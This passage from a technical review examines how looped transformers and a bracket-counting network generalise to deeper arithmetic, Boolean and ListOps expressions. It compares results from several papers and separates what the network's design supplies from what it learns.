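| Arithmetic, function of distance (FIRE) | 1 of 5 | 100% | 23% | 3% |
| Boolean, learned vectors | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Boolean, rotation | 5 of 5 | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| Boolean, function of distance (FIRE) | 3 of 5 | 100% | 61% | 44% |
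| ListOps, learned vectors | 1 of 5 | 98% | 37% | 7% |
| ListOps, rotation | 1 of 5 | 100% | 43% | 8% |
| ListOps, function of distance (FIRE) | 1 of 5 | 97% | 38% | 12% |

The arithmetic scores at depth 3 are no better than a model might get by always answering 0, which is correct for 18.5% of random expressions at depth 1 and for more at greater depths.

However, each arithmetic score comes from a single run, and the run with rotations scored only 73% on the depth-2 test. The other 12 arithmetic runs had not learned the training depths after 50 rounds of training. Ito and colleagues say these runs had not converged, and do not claim that the architecture cannot learn the task. Grokking is another reason to be cautious about such short training.

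The Boolean results are better evidence. Thirteen of 15 networks fitted the training depths, and the averages at depth 3 were between 50% and 61%, when guessing gives 50%. (An accuracy of 12% at depth 10 is so far below guessing that those networks presumably often output something other than true or false.)

But even there, the inputs got longer as well as deeper. Arithmetic expressions of depth 2 have at most 13 symbols, while those of depth 3 averaged about 17, and Boolean formulas grow in a similar way. Learned position vectors beyond the training lengths keep their random starting values. The networks had also never run for more than two passes, whereas those of Fan and colleagues trained with up to about 20. Two levels of nesting give an ordinary looped transformer few examples of a step to repeat. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that bracketed inputs alone do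 not make training on two levels of nesting enough.

A continuous recursive network had the same difficulty, although it had about 118 times as many weights as the bracket-counting network. On ListOps, its average accuracy fell from 96% at depth 2 to 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10. The shallow training set is a likely cause, since such networks had done well on longer inputs after ordinary ListOps training.

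### Looped systems with less built in

A large part of the problem is finding the operations that are ready to evaluate. Bracket counting does this with a built-in rule, but the system in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) has to learn it. One small transformer marks where each ready operation ends, a second rewrites the marked pieces, and an outside program repeats the two steps. After training on Boolean formulas up to depth 5, the system was right 66.7% of the time at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a transformer that answered in one pass. If a failed round made the final answer a random guess between true and false, 66.7% would mean that each of the 12 rounds succeeded about 91% of the time.

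The same work separates depth from length, which few of the other experiments do. A transformer trained on formulas with at most five operators was tested on larger ones. Among formulas with ten operators, its accuracy was 80% at depth 4, 62% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 51% at depth 7. On average, accuracy correlated at −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. The second figure understates the effect of length, because most of the drop came soon after formulas exceeded the training length. At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operators to 70% with seven, then fluctuated between 66% and 80%.

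Even a network that has learned the right step may become less accurate as it repeats that step. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) traced how this happens in looped transformers that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens. On 30-token inputs, one network got 5.5% of a set of later steps right. When they replaced its internal state with the state from the same pass of a run on the first 20 tokens, it got 83.6% of those steps right. The network could evidently still carry out the step, but its state had degraded.

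Rounding prevents this kind of drift, and *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it helps. The task is to solve a set of equations modulo 23, such as x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, and an answer counts as correct only if every variable is right. The training problems had up to 32 variables, and the test problems had up to 128.

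A transformer that wrote out its steps handled about 40 variables. A looped transformer trained on the correct values after each pass did better, but its accuracy fell slowly as the problems grew. Converting its vectors to discrete symbols between passes improved the results considerably. Also training it to repair deliberately corrupted values made it nearly perfect at every size tested. In this task, the equations name the inputs of each operation, so the network has no brackets to match, but it must learn to find those inputs.

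Correct answers on longer inputs also do not prove that a looped network computes every intermediate result. Liang and colleagues trained networks to repeat the update s → sx + 1 modulo M, with a new x at each step. One type generalised to longer inputs for all five composite moduli they tried and for the prime 11, but not for the primes 19 and 29. With a composite modulus, a network can ignore much of the input. For example, modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and later by 5 removes the starting value, since 5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which equals 6. Modulo a prime, only multiplying by 0 does this. Accordingly, the researchers could recover nearly all the intermediate values from the network modulo 11, but modulo 50 they could detect the early ones only faintly. The bracket-counting network was tested modulo 10, where similar shortcuts exist, but its rounding makes every intermediate result explicit.

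Results for looped transformers also vary widely between seeds. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some runs on binary addition stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others collapsed soon after them. Running too many passes can also spoil an answer that was already right. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) cites work from 2022 that called this failure "overthinking". *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees for how far a trained loop can go and when extra passes become harmful. The bracket-counting network avoids the problem because it stops when no brackets are left.

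### Passes compared with written steps

A network that writes out its work, like those of Feng and colleagues, performs one reduction at a time, while a looped network can perform all the reductions at one level together. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that the number of written steps need only grow with the number of operations, and the number of passes through the loop need only grow with the depth. A balanced expression with 1,024 digits has 1,023 operations but a depth of 10. In a chain such as (1+(2+(3+4))), the depth equals the number of operations.

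They also prove that looped transformers with about log n passes can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows with log n. With the same number of written steps instead, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. These theorems allow the network to change and widen as the input length grows, so they do not guarantee that one trained network will work at all lengths.

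In Xu and Sato's experiment on arithmetic expressions, a looped transformer scored 43.7% with two passes and 99.4% with four. A transformer with written steps scored 48.2% with 32 steps and 82.5% with 64. A pass takes more computation than a written step because it updates every position, though Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time on modern hardware. The experiment tested expressive power and does not show that either network would handle deeper expressions than it was trained on. Written steps have an advantage on other tasks because a model can sample them at random, which helps it estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

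Fewer passes than one per level can be enough. Circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate any Boolean formula, however unbalanced, so by the same theorem about log n passes are enough in principle for an input of n symbols. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that a looped transformer can also recognise every context-free language, including the Dyck languages, in about log n passes. The general construction adds on the order of n⁶ blank positions to the input, or n³ (a million for 100 symbols) if each string can be parsed in only one way.

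### What was given and what was learned

The perfect score at depth 30 reflects both the design of the bracket-counting network and its training.

| Part | Supplied by the designers | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ready operations | Counting from both ends, taking the highest count, splitting the marked positions into groups | Which symbols count as 1 and −1 |
| Gathering inputs | Attention confined to one group, vectors passed on unchanged | Which symbols go to the operator's position |
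| Computing results | Rounding to exact symbols | The lookup table |
| Repeating | Reuse of the layer, copying of unmarked positions, the stopping rule | Nothing |

Full bracketing also helps the network, because the input shows the order of evaluation. Ito and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that without brackets the network would have to infer the structure, a case their theorems do not cover. They aim for exactness and a proof of correctness, accept less flexibility in return, and do not present the design as a neutral test of transformers. Earlier networks with fewer constraints, such as the Neural Data Router, generalised well but not perfectly.

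That is a reasonable aim, but weights set by hand would also give 100% at depth 30, so the score doesn't measure how much the network learned. The convergence rate is more informative. In 28 of 30 runs, the network learned which symbols open and close a bracket and filled in the table, using only final answers and their positions. This is a real result about training networks with rounded weights, but it is little evidence about whether an ordinary transformer would discover bracket counting.

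Whether a test measures learning depends on which mistakes the network's design still allows, so there is no fixed amount of built-in structure at which it stops doing so. An ordinary looped transformer can fail to match brackets, overwrite a number it will need later, or run for too long, so a high score at new depths would be evidence that it had learned to avoid all three. In the bracket-counting network, correct counting weights rule out the first mistake, and the other parts of the design rule out the other two. The network's table would be the easiest part to test more strictly. If the experimenters left some of the 110 combinations out of training, the network would have to infer sums and products it had never seen, which the design does not supply.
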